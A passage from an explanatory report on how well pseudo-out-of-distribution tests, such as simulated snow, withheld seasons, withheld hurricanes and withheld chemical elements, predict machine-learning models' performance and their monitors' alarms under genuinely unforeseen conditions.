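Even a perfect match between simulated and real snow would not be enough to show that these tests predict performance under real novelty. ACDC's photographs are real, but its conditions (night, fog, rain and snow) were chosen in advance, as the simulated filters were. For a model trained on Cityscapes, ACDC is therefore still a pseudo-OOD set, and the correlation of 0.76 is between two kinds of pseudo-OOD test.

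Simulated scores can predict ACDC scores well, and ACDC scores can predict scores in a new condition well, while simulated scores predict scores in the new condition poorly. Suppose that simulated scores have a correlation of 0.76 with ACDC scores, and that ACDC scores have the same correlation with scores in volcanic ash. The second figure is hypothetical, because nobody has tested these models in ash. The correlation between simulated scores and scores in ash could then be anything from about 0.16 to 1. It would be 0.58 if the part of the simulated scores that ACDC scores do not explain were unrelated to performance in ash.

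Taori and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own work. They chose their natural shifts because researchers already used them widely, and they expect that there are others their tests miss. If generally better models also do better in ash, ranking models by their scores on filtered images may still be useful there, but so may ranking them by their scores on clean images. The filters are worth using only if they predict performance better than clean images do, and no one has measured whether that is true for unforeseen weather.

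## Do alarms that recognise bad weather recognise the unknown?

A model that does badly in unforeseen weather is less dangerous if a monitor raises the alarm. To test a monitor, developers fit it to clear-weather images, have it score new clear-weather images and withheld snow images, and calculate the AUROC. They don't need to label any objects, because the weather label alone determines whether an alarm counts as correct.

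A monitor that measured only contrast could score close to 100% on dense fog, because fog lowers the contrast of nearly everything in a picture. But it would score about 50% at telling sunny streets with a moose from sunny streets without one, because a moose hardly changes the picture's overall contrast.

### A monitor for degraded images

The monitor that Becker and colleagues built is meant to recognise degraded images. It is a small extra branch on an object detector. The branch takes signals from several of the detector's layers and turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers. *Contrastive* training moves the vectors of some images together and those of others apart:

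1. The researchers draw a random sequence of effects, such as blur followed by noise, and apply it to two different photographs.
2. Training moves these two vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors of images with other sequences. The two photographs show different things, so the branch has to represent the damage and not the content.
3. The researchers also enlarge the middle of each degraded image to full size, which costs detail. Training pushes the enlarged version away from the original, so the branch learns to register small losses of sharpness.

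The *prototype* is the average vector of clean images. An image's score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the prototype, so the score is 0 when the two point the same way and rises as the angle grows.

Becker and colleagues keep the branch separate because its training conflicts with the detector's. When they trained a detector's own layers only to recognise damage, the detector became much worse at finding objects. It was still moderately worse when they trained it on both tasks.

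On COCO photographs altered with a mixture of filters like those in ImageNet-C, the monitor's AUROC rose from 88.64% at the lowest severity to 97.14% at the highest. At the highest severity, the best of five general-purpose OOD monitors reached 86%, and the best signal from a detector's own uncertainty reached 78%.

One of their comparisons shows that a monitor can do fairly well on this test without any information about the detector. BRISQUE, a standard measure of picture quality that uses only the pixels, scored 75% at the lowest severity, while the five general-purpose monitors scored between 63% and 66%.

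A monitor with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a particular threshold. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean images trigger a false alarm, Becker and colleagues' monitor missed 9% of the images at the highest severity and 26% at the lowest. To catch 95% of the mildly degraded images, it would have to flag 57% of the clean ones.

### From filters to real weather

The monitor did less well on real weather. Becker and colleagues trained one version without simulated weather and another with weather filters from ImageNet-C, then tested both on clear and bad-weather photographs from three driving datasets. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

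| Real weather | Dataset | Trained without weather filters | Trained with weather filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Seeing Through Fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Dense fog | DSERT-RoLL | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| Heavy snow | Seeing Through Fog | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Heavy snow | DSERT-RoLL | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| Heavy rain | Seeing Through Fog | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| Heavy rain | BDD100K | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| Heavy rain | DSERT-RoLL | 64.2 | 81.3 |
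| Light snow | DSERT-RoLL | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| Light rain | DSERT-RoLL | 60.3 | 77.6 |

Scores on the filtered images predicted these levels badly. When trained without weather filters, the monitor scored about 99% on simulated fog at every severity, but only 77% and 91% on real dense fog. Heavy snow scores also differed by 16 points between two datasets, though some of this gap may come from differences in the cameras and streets.

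Training with weather filters raised the average over the seven heavy-weather tests from 76% to 86%. This is good evidence that simulated weather can prepare a monitor for real weather of the same kind. Becker and colleagues write that light weather gained less than heavy weather, but in their own figures light snow gained 30 points and heavy snow in the same dataset gained 10.

The version without weather filters is more relevant for predicting how the monitor would react to volcanic ash, because the developers had not prepared that version for snow, fog or rain. Its scores range from 51%, which is close to guessing, to 91%.

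Familiarity does not fully explain which effects the monitor recognises, though. On filters like those in ImageNet-C, it scored above 99% for every type of noise and blur, which resemble effects it had trained on, even at the lowest severity. It scored 55% at that severity on spatter, which has no close counterpart in its training. But it also missed some of the effects it had trained on. It scored 48% on the mildest level of the Gaussian blur used in training, and about 50% at four of the five severities of darkening, which ash would also cause.

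### What an image-quality score leaves out

Missing a slightly darkened image is a fault in the monitor only if the detector does worse on that image. To see whether the effects that are easier to recognise also do more harm, Becker and colleagues compared the monitor's AUROC with the detector's loss of average precision for 24 effects at five severities each. The rank correlation was 0.85. Kendall's τ was 0.65, which means that the effect that was easier to recognise also did more harm in about 83% of pairs.

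The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, partly because the AUROC cannot rise above 100% while the detector's losses keep growing. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against using the AUROC to predict how often the detector will fail. The rank correlation is encouraging, but it compares effects, not individual images, and it partly reflects the fact that higher severities are both easier to see and more harmful. The researchers calculated it for artificial effects like those used in training, so it is weak evidence about snow and even weaker evidence about ash.

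They also state that their method does not explicitly address semantic shift. It is designed to ignore a picture's content, and clean photographs from different datasets received similar vectors. This should prevent false alarms when a car drives into a new city, but a sharp photograph of a moose in sunshine should also receive a normal score. A car would therefore need a separate monitor for unfamiliar objects.

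### Unknown objects on Indian roads

Monitors for unfamiliar objects usually score every pixel instead of the whole image. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, presents ISSU, a collection of photographs from Indian roads for testing such monitors. The 3,436 training images contain only the 19 Cityscapes classes. The 980 images in the main test set also contain unknown objects on or near the road, such as tyres, animals and piles of sand. These objects make up about 2% of the pixels.

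ISSU separates several causes of failure that most tests mix together. To measure the effect of an unfamiliar country, a tester can train one monitor on the Indian images and another on Cityscapes, then run both on the same Indian test images. The table gives results for three monitors, in per cent. Average precision is higher when the highest-scoring pixels belong to unknown objects. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects.

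| Monitor | Average precision, trained in India | Average precision, trained on Cityscapes | False alarms, trained in India | False alarms, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.1 | 56.4 | 3.9 | 80.7 |
| UNO | 71.4 | 55.5 | 3.0 | 92.9 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 | 11.4 | 39.4 | 73.7 |

Both tests used the same unknown objects, but the monitors trained on Cityscapes raised far more false alarms than those trained on Indian data. The three monitors ranked in the same order in both tests by average precision, but not by false-alarm rate. UNO had the lowest false-alarm rate when trained on Indian data and the highest when trained on Cityscapes.

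Laskar and colleagues also compared daylight with what they call low light, a mixture of night, dawn, rain and fog. In low light, RbA's average precision fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. The most likely explanation is that most of the unknown objects still stood out, but a few became so hard to distinguish that, to catch them, the threshold had to fall below the scores of most ordinary pixels. Because the conditions are mixed, we can't tell how much of this comes from the weather.

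Changing the camera also had a large effect. The average precision of the RbA version trained in India fell to 37.7% on video clips from an ordinary dashcam.

A snow test barely measures the effect of object size, because snowfall usually affects much of the picture. Laskar and colleagues sorted the unknown objects into four size groups and calculated an F1 score for each. A monitor called EAM scored 17% on the smallest group, 40% on the next, 74% on large objects and 68% on very large ones. A monitor that recognises every snowstorm may therefore miss a small object, such as a tyre far ahead.

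ISSU is still a pseudo-OOD set, since its annotators chose what counted as unknown. They excluded common objects outside the 19 classes, such as auto-rickshaws, from the scoring.

### Weather and unknown objects together

A road-scene model should work in fog and still flag unknown objects there, such as a moose. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, examined whether training for one of these aims harms the other. They trained models on Cityscapes and tested them on 200 ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and night, into which an image generator had painted unknown objects.

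A model with ordinary training had an average precision of 3.9% on the unknown objects and a mean IoU of 46.9% on the known classes. Training with altered colours, blur and similar changes raised the mean IoU to 48.6% but lowered the average precision to 2.1%. PEBAL, a method for detecting unknown objects, raised the average precision to 20.7% but lowered the mean IoU to 45.6%. Both losses are small, and another method for coping with new conditions slightly improved both figures.

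Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only to handle new conditions tends to become confident about unknown objects too, while a model trained only to detect unknown objects tends to become uncertain about familiar objects that look unusual. The confusion they describe comes mostly from features such as a car's colour or a pedestrian's clothing, and less from the weather.

A model's ability to detect unknown objects can also vary separately from its ability to label known classes. RPL, another method for detecting unknown objects, had an average precision of 67.4% in rain and 74.3% at night, while its mean IoU on known classes fell from 50.9% in rain to 24.4% at night. A tester who saw only the known-class scores would have expected RPL to miss more unknown objects at night.

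Gao and colleagues then generated training scenes that combined a change of conditions with an unknown object. They trained the model to be more uncertain about the unknown object than about a familiar car, but equally uncertain about the car before and after the change of conditions. This raised the average precision to 82.4% and the mean IoU to 54.1%.

A model can therefore learn to separate weather from unknown objects, at least when its developers know which weather to expect, as they did here. The instructions to the image generator named all four of ACDC's conditions. Another weakness of the test is that a monitor may react partly to traces the generator leaves around the painted objects.

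### New classes in ordinary photographs

Photographs of unknown objects often come from a different source than the training data, so a monitor may recognise the style of the pictures instead of the objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set that largely removes this problem. They used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and took the unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way.

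They removed classes that overlap with familiar ones, such as frozen desserts, which include ice cream. They also removed classes that people easily confuse, such as violas and violins. After about 26 hours of selecting and checking by hand, they had 31,807 images of 637 new classes.

They then compared these images with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings and sculptures. For a fair comparison, they used a separate network to group images by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph. At similar distances, the newer monitors recognised the change of style more easily than the new classes.

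Two other results support this. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer or its 98% confidence, but it moved the picture by almost 40 percentage points in two monitors' rankings. The monitors also reacted strongly to covariate shift when Yang and colleagues attached them to untrained networks, which had learned no classes.

On the new classes, the newer monitors hardly improved on a simple baseline from 2017, which uses the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. ImageNet-OOD shows that a monitor can score well on unfamiliar conditions without being much good at detecting unfamiliar classes, though it contains no road scenes and was not designed to test weather.

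A test with simulated snow supports this. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues collected 12 test sets covering five types of shift, including severe corruptions (snow, blur, noise and brightness) and new classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for four monitors attached to the same Vision Transformer.

| Monitor | Corruptions | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 95.6 | 89.2 |
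| DICE | 86.7 | 55.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 83.3 | 97.4 |
| CADet (simplified) | 79.7 | 20.9 |

CADet rated corrupted images as more unusual than clean ones about four times in five (an AUROC of about 0.8), but it usually rated new classes as more normal than familiar ones. The monitor that detected corruptions best ranked 13th of 17 at detecting new classes. Across all 17 existing monitors in the results, the rank correlation between corruption and new-class scores works out at about 0.30 for the Vision Transformer and 0.55 for ResNet-50.

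A developer who chose a monitor by its score on corruptions would therefore do somewhat better than chance on new classes, but not reliably. With 17 monitors, many closely related, a correlation of 0.30 could easily be a coincidence. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that such monitors "can only reliably detect unexpected inputs that they have been specifically designed to expect".

### What should set off the alarm?

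So far, an alarm has counted as correct whenever the input differed from the training data. Many researchers now reject this standard. Yang and colleagues describe a group of recent papers on *failure detection*, in which a monitor should flag an image only if the model gets it wrong. Under this rule, a snowy image that the model handles well should not raise an alarm, but a clear-day image that it gets wrong should.

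This example uses two invented monitors attached to the same model. The model gets 960 of 1,000 clear images and 900 of 1,000 snow images right.

| Images | Number | Alarms from monitor A | Alarms from monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, model right | 960 | 40 | 19 |
| Clear, model wrong | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| Snow, model right | 900 | 855 | 18 |
| Snow, model wrong | 100 | 95 | 90 |

Monitor A is excellent at recognising snow. It flags 95% of the snow images and only 5% of the clear ones. Monitor B flags about 11% of the snow images, so it would fail the test.

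Monitor B is better at recognising the model's mistakes. It catches 126 of the 140 (90%) and flags only 2% of the images the model gets right. Monitor A catches 75% of the mistakes but also flags 48% of the images the model gets right. In snow, monitor A raises the alarm equally often whether the model is right or wrong, so its alarms don't help find mistakes there.

The choice of test images can hide this weakness. Guille-Escuret and colleagues include an error-detection test for corruptions, which compares corrupted images that the model gets wrong with clean images that it gets right. Monitor A would easily pass such a test, flagging 95% of the mistakes with a 4% false-alarm rate, because the test would not count the 855 unnecessary alarms in snow.

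The case for flagging only failures is strongest when alarms are disruptive. If every alarm made a car stop, monitor A would stop it for 95% of snow images, although the model gets 90% of them right. A driver in a snowy country such as Norway would probably soon switch the monitor off.

Flagging every departure also has practical advantages. Becker and colleagues point out that developers rarely have a full set of labelled failures to train on. They treat the alarm as an early warning, after which the system could take another picture, process the image or switch to a different model. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also cite security, because an attempt to fool a model is worth knowing about even when it fails.

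A monitor's score for detecting failures also depends on the model. Suppose the model in the example improves until it gets 980 of the 1,000 snow images right, while monitor A still flags 95% of them. The share of its alarms raised on images the model got wrong falls from about 10% to 3%, although neither the monitor nor the images have changed. Developers who judge a monitor by how well it detects failures therefore have to test it again after every update to the model.

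Under both targets, a monitor should raise an alarm on an unknown object such as a moose, which the classifier is bound to get wrong. The targets differ on familiar objects that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues found that newer monitors improved on older benchmarks mainly by raising fewer alarms on these objects. That makes them better at finding new classes, but they miss more of the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones.

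The case for flagging every departure from the training data is stronger for volcanic ash than for snow. Developers can measure how well a model handles snow and decide that snow alone should not stop the car. They have not measured how it handles ash, so they cannot say in advance that an alarm would be unnecessary. But flagging helps only if the monitor reacts to ash, and a high AUROC on snow is weak evidence that it will.

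## Experiments that withhold seasons and storms

Weather archives cover decades, so researchers can withhold a season from training and check whether the result predicts performance in a later, warmer climate. They can also withhold all the strong storms and test the model on one. These experiments approximate a comparison that is impossible for road-scene models, between the score in withheld snow and the score in a condition that has not yet occurred.

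### Seasons as a stand-in for a warmer climate

A *climate emulator* is a machine-learning model that imitates all or part of a physical climate simulation using much less computation. Its developers train it on the past or present climate but need it for a future one, and Stanley-Clamp and colleagues point out that there is no test set for the future. Physical simulations of the future could serve as one, but they take a lot of computation, and the real future may differ from all of them. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues instead build a test by withholding seasons from the training data.

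Climate scientists already use seasons in a similar way. Snow reflects sunlight, so when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat and melts more snow. How strongly a physical climate model reproduces this effect each spring gives some indication of how strongly it will do so over decades of warming. Scientists call such a link between present variation and future change an *emergent constraint*. This is a good reason to try seasons as a test, but a physical model applies the same equations in every season, whereas a neural network may get a season right by fitting patterns that hold only in that season.

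To check whether seasons work for neural networks, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The task was to predict a month's precipitation at one point on a grid from three numbers: the air temperature near the ground, the total water vapour overhead, and the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. The experiment had four steps:

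1. They drew 200 random designs for a simple neural network, with two to six hidden layers, 64 to 1,024 units per layer, and different learning rates and other settings.
2. They trained each design on the cooler season of every year from 1979 to 2025 and tested it on the warmer season.
3. They trained each design again from scratch on all months of 1979–1988 and tested it on all months of 2019–2025.
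4. They discarded designs whose training error was among the worst tenth in either case, and correlated the two test errors of the rest.

They did this separately for the tropics and the mid-latitudes of each hemisphere. In three of the four regions, designs with lower error in the withheld season also tended to have lower error in the later climate, and the correlation was statistically significant. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that the seasonal test is "an effective proxy" for performance under climate change. This is unusually direct evidence for rank prediction, because the second test uses a change that actually happened.

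### The region where the ranking failed

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues explain the exception by the size of the climate shift. A change of season separates designs well if it raises their errors by amounts ranging from 20% to 80%. But if 40 years of climate change raises every design's error by only 1% or 2%, random variation in training can determine their ranking, so a correlation with that ranking means little. In the conference poster *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner (2026) write that the seasonal test works only if the climate-change signal is strong.

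It is plausible that a shift in time has a mild effect. *Do machine learning climate models work in changing climate dynamics?* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did about as well under such a shift as at baseline, or better. Their errors generally rose when the source of the data changed.

The explanation would be more useful if a developer could tell beforehand where the seasonal test will work. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues say a developer can do this with the ratio of each design's test error to its training error. If this ratio hardly varies between designs under climate change, the ranking is unreliable. But calculating it requires test data from the later climate, which nobody has for 2060. A developer could use the change up to now instead, assuming that regions with a weak signal so far will still have one later.

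### How much the seasonal result supports

If about 170 of the 200 designs remain, even a correlation as weak as 0.15 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a test with that correlation would put two designs in the right order only 55% of the time. A developer therefore needs to check how strong the correlation is in the region of interest, as well as whether it is significant, because its strength varied between regions.

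The two tests also share some data. The seasonal test covers every year up to 2025, so in a given region its test set includes the 21 warm-season months of 2019–2025, which are a quarter of the 84 months in the climate test. The networks in the seasonal test had also trained on the cool seasons of the later climate. A stricter seasonal test would use only the seasons of 1979–1988, all that a researcher would have had at the end of 1988. One could then check whether its ranking held 30 years later.

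As with the filtered road scenes, better models may simply do better everywhere. A model trained with a badly chosen learning rate will probably have high error in any season and any decade. The comparison would be more convincing if it showed that seasonal error predicts later error better than ordinary test error does.

Ordinary test data is not always enough. *CERA* (2025) compares several models of small-scale atmospheric processes in a simulated present-day climate and in one that is 4 °C warmer. In the present-day climate, all the models reproduced the distribution of precipitation about equally well. In the warmer climate, one greatly overestimated tropical precipitation and another underestimated it. An ordinary test could not have ranked these models for the warmer climate. A seasonal test might have, but whether it would have is unknown.

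Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat a change of season as a covariate shift, since the laws of physics are the same in January and July. That holds for the atmosphere as a whole but less clearly for this task, because the network has only three inputs. The same temperature, pressure height and water vapour may go with steady rain from a winter front or a short summer thunderstorm, so the correct answer for a given input can change with the season.

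The loss in a withheld season also probably overstates the loss over the 40 years, because the seasonal shift is larger than the shift from climate change, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues note on their poster. A developer could correct for this only with some measurements from the later climate, just as correcting for simulated fog requires some measurements from real fog.

Finally, scientists had long expected the later climate to be warmer and moister, and moving from a cool season to a warm one changes the inputs in much the same direction. This resemblance makes the seasonal test promising for climate change, but it gives no reason to expect the same ranking after a change in a different direction, such as a volcanic eruption that dims the sun.

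### Larger emulators and larger shifts

The 200 networks are far simpler than the emulators that climate scientists want to use, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues ran a second test on seven other designs: the five best entries from a public competition, a U-Net that had already run stably for five simulated years inside a climate simulation, and a small network for reference. These emulators predict how clouds and other small-scale processes affect the air and the surface below. The data come from ClimSim, a ten-year simulation of an unchanging climate. The upper atmosphere drifted from year to year in the raw data, so the researchers blanked out the top 15 of the 60 atmospheric levels to keep the drift from being confused with seasonal changes.

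They trained 336 models, one for each combination of seven designs, four regions, four seasons and three random starts. They tested each model on the three seasons it had not seen, which gave 1,008 results. For each result, they calculated a relative error by comparing the model with one trained on the test season, then examined how that error related to the size of the shift.

They measured the size of a shift by the *energy distance*, which is twice the average distance between a state from one season and a state from the other, minus the average distance between two states within each season. Suppose winter temperatures are 0 and 2 °C and summer temperatures are 20 and 22 °C. The average distance is then 20 between the seasons and 1 within each (counting each value's zero distance from itself), so the energy distance is 40 − 1 − 1 = 38. The real calculation uses many variables.

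Relative error tended to rise with energy distance no matter how the researchers grouped the results. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation in each grouping.

| Results grouped by | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.45 (northern tropics) | 0.57 (northern mid-latitudes) |
| Physical process | 0.32 (heat and moisture) | 0.54 (rain, snow and wind) |
| Training season | 0.21 (September–November) | 0.48 (December–February) |
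| Model design | 0.34 (U-Net) | 0.54 (an encoder-decoder network) |

These correlations show that larger shifts usually do more damage, but they are too weak to usefully predict how much damage a given shift will do. At a correlation of 0.5, knowing the size of the shift would reduce the typical prediction error by only 13%.

One reason is that an overall distance counts variables that hardly matter for the task. Models trained on December–February predicted radiation at the surface better in March–May than in September–November, although March–May was further away by energy distance. The heat radiation that reaches the ground depends mainly on the temperature and humidity of the air, and March–May was closer to the training season in both. The researchers needed to know the physics of the task to choose the right variables. A developer may not know which variables matter for an unforeseen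 condition.

ClimSim contains no warmer climate, so this second test does not show whether the seasons rank these larger emulators correctly for the future. It does raise a problem for any such ranking, because the model that loses the least accuracy in a new season may not be the most accurate one there. For the radiation task, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also built a physical model with 38 adjustable parameters and compared it with a neural network that has 8.4 million. The physical model lost much less of its accuracy in a new season, but the network was still more accurate in every season they tested.

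The better choice may therefore depend on the size of the shift. Suppose the network's error is 0.10 in its training season and rises by 20% with each step away, while the physical model's error starts at 0.20 and rises by 5% per step. After three steps, the network's error is still lower (0.17 against 0.23), but after six it is higher (0.30 against 0.27). If the withheld season is three steps away, the network will do better in the test, but choosing it would be a mistake for a shift of six steps.

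### Removing the strongest storms

The second experiment tests a weather model on events outside the range of its training data. Climate scientists call a weather event a *grey swan* if it is physically possible but missing from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial grey swans by removing strong tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from the model's training data.

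The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. It uses each prediction as the next input, so 20 steps give a five-day forecast. Sun and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at sea level, so the researchers counted a storm in the tropics as strong if this pressure fell below 988 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale.

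Each snapshot covers the whole planet, so removing a storm also removes all the other weather at that moment. Removing every strong storm cost a quarter of the data. A model trained on the rest might do worse simply because it had less data, or because it had seen less of the hurricane season. Sun and colleagues therefore compared five training sets:

| Version | Snapshots removed | Snapshots with strong storms that remain |
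|---|---|---|
| Full | None | All |
| Rand | A random quarter, none with strong storms | All |
| noTC | All with a strong storm anywhere in the tropics | None |
| noWP | Those with a strong storm in the Western Pacific | About half |
| noNA | Those with a strong storm in the North Atlantic | About nine-tenths |

Rand is the main control. Its training data has the same number of snapshots as noTC's and the same seasonal distribution, so if Rand forecasts strong storms well and noTC does not, the missing storms are the likely cause. Sun and colleagues also trained five copies of each version from different random starting weights, to separate the effect of the storms from chance differences in training.

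All 25 models started from random weights, which avoids using pretrained image models whose training data already included snow. Training from scratch took about a week per model on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days in total.

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in which the pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, though by the official scale, which is based on wind speed, there were more than 20 Category 5 storms in those years. For each storm, each of the five copies of a version made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm and 5,100 in all. Because these forecasts cover only 20 storms, the number of storms is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of forecasts.

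### A ceiling near the training data

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a clear example. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Full and Rand forecast this intensification fairly well, though about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all their forecasts. In every noTC forecast, the storm weakened at first and then strengthened slowly, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days.

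The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, noTC predicted some strengthening on the first day. As the real storm passed 988 hPa, the forecast strengthening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after a storm had passed that point, noTC predicted that it would weaken back towards the pressures in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become unstable and was about to produce nonsense.

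Full and Rand also underestimated the storms somewhat but performed about equally well, so losing a quarter of the data can't explain noTC's failure.

The usual scores did not reveal any of this. Full, Rand and noTC were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather, and weaker tropical cyclones (Categories 1 and 2). They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. In Taori and colleagues' tests on photographs, accuracy on the standard set predicted accuracy on some new sets almost perfectly. Here, the three versions had nearly the same ordinary scores but still differed greatly on the storms that matter most.

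The failure would also have been hard to notice during use. The noTC forecasts for Lee showed a moderate Category 3 storm, which is an ordinary intensity for a hurricane. Forecasters often treat differences between forecasts as a sign of uncertainty, but all 255 showed Lee weakening at first.

A check against physics would not have helped much either. In a real cyclone, well above the ground, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of rotation:

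g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that reflects the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of both Full and noTC broke this balance, and neither was clearly worse. A monitor that flagged any forecast that broke the balance would therefore have flagged the good forecasts as well as the bad ones.

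The withheld storms are only a pseudo-OOD set, since the real grey swan for the full model is a storm stronger than any in its record. The experiment suggests that the full model would underestimate such a storm too, but not by how much. Repeating it with several thresholds, such as 1,000, 988 and 975 hPa, would show whether the ceiling always lies a similar distance beyond the strongest storm in training. If it does, a developer could estimate the full model's ceiling instead of guessing it from a single threshold.

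Sun and colleagues expect other current weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way. But they tested only FourCastNet, partly because training it takes little compute. They also leave open whether a model could learn some other kinds of extreme weather from milder examples.

### New here or new anywhere

The noTC training data contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released when water vapour condenses. Low pressure reliably comes with strong wind near the surface in the tropics, but the link is much weaker further from the equator. A developer who checked only whether the training data covered the full range of pressures would have found nothing missing, even though none of the storms with pressures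 this low worked like a typhoon.

The two remaining versions were each trained without strong storms from one ocean region. The noWP version's training data had no strong storms from the Western Pacific but kept those from the Atlantic and elsewhere. Tested on Category 5 storms in the Western Pacific, it predicted that every one would strengthen, and for many storms its pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, it did about as well as the full model. The noNA version likewise predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the North Atlantic. Sun and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, because the inputs implicitly encode each storm's location, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

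The experiment therefore separates two kinds of novelty. A storm is *new at this place* if the training data contain similar storms only from other regions, and *new anywhere* if they contain no similar storms. FourCastNet performed fairly well on the first kind but failed on the second.

Both regional versions still did worse than the full model. Sun and colleagues suggest that these versions had too few strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for noWP, which lost about half of the strong-storm snapshots, but less convincing for noNA, which lost only about a tenth. The change of ocean therefore probably had some effect of its own. Removing the same number of strong storms at random from all oceans, as a control, could settle this.

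The distinction also affects what counts as a record. Suppose a town has never been hotter than 36 °C and then reaches 40 °C. Climate scientists would call this unprecedented because they would compare it with the town's own history. A global weather model usually rescales temperature by the worldwide average and spread, and its training data contain 40 °C every summer in hotter places. The day may therefore not be new for the model, if the heat arises in a similar way in both places.

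Tests of road-scene models rarely distinguish weather that is new everywhere from weather that is new only in a particular place. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector only on clear-weather drives, so snowfall was new to it on every street, except for any it saw in pretraining. A company that has recorded snow in Canada and wants to expand to Norway faces the second, milder kind of novelty. A test that withholds all snow would probably underestimate how well that company's detector will work in Norway. A test that withholds only one city's snow would overestimate how well a detector handles volcanic ash, which is missing from all of its training data.

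One way to prepare a model for a storm with no precedent in any region is to add similar storms to its training data. Giving more weight to rare storms cannot help if the training data has none, so Sun and colleagues suggest generating strong storms with physics-based models. This would work only for events that somebody has already thought to simulate.

For a truly unforeseen condition, a developer would have to judge whether anything in the training data resembles it in the way that matters. Typhoons in the training data helped with hurricanes half a world away, but storms from outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were as low as those of typhoons. Meteorologists can explain the difference because they know what drives each kind of storm. Ash on a street looks a little like snow and a little like dust, but we have no comparable theory for judging which resemblance,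 if either, would matter for a neural network.

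## The same design in materials science, mapping and language models

Most of the tests described so far withhold or imitate weather, so some of their weaknesses could come from weather itself. Snow, for example, hides objects and coincides with short days and particular regions. Researchers in materials science, mapping and language-model safety use the same design with different kinds of groups. Some have also measured whether a withheld group lies outside the training data.

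### Leaving out an element

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which they withheld one group of crystals and trained models on the rest. The models predicted a crystal's *formation energy*, roughly the energy gained or lost when its elements combine. The withheld group was every crystal that contained a particular element, such as magnesium, every crystal that contained any element from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a particular symmetry. The data came from three databases of physics calculations, with between 76,000 and about a million entries each.

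They scored the models by *R²*, which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the test group's average. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative score is worse. At 0.95, the model's total squared error is 5% of the total from predicting the average.

ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that withheld one element from the Materials Project database. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees, did so in 68%. Scores were this high even though withholding an element looks like a severe test to a chemist, because the training data then contain nothing about how that element bonds.

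One reason is that these models describe an element by properties such as electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) and position in the periodic table, so a model trained on cobalt and copper can treat nickel as something in between. Li and colleagues also tried a small dataset of about 1,200 crystals, limited to the six neighbouring elements from chromium to copper. XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on a withheld element, compared with 0.93 in an ordinary test.

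LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of each crystal, lacks this advantage, because nothing in the symbols "Ni" and "Co" indicates that the two elements are similar. It did well in ordinary tests but came last in most tests that withheld an element.

*Accelerated discovery of multi-elemental reverse water-gas shift catalysts* describes the same effect in a search for new catalysts, which found some containing elements absent from the training data. The paper calls this extrapolation in materials science terms, but interpolation in the numbers that describe the elements. Whether an element counts as new therefore depends on how the model represents it.

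Withholding a type of symmetry was an even easier test. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every *space group*, the finest symmetry class. Li and colleagues point out that a slight distortion can give a cubic crystal a different symmetry label. Even with all the cubic crystals removed, the training data may still contain near-copies of them, like neighbouring frames from a single drive.

### Which items belong together

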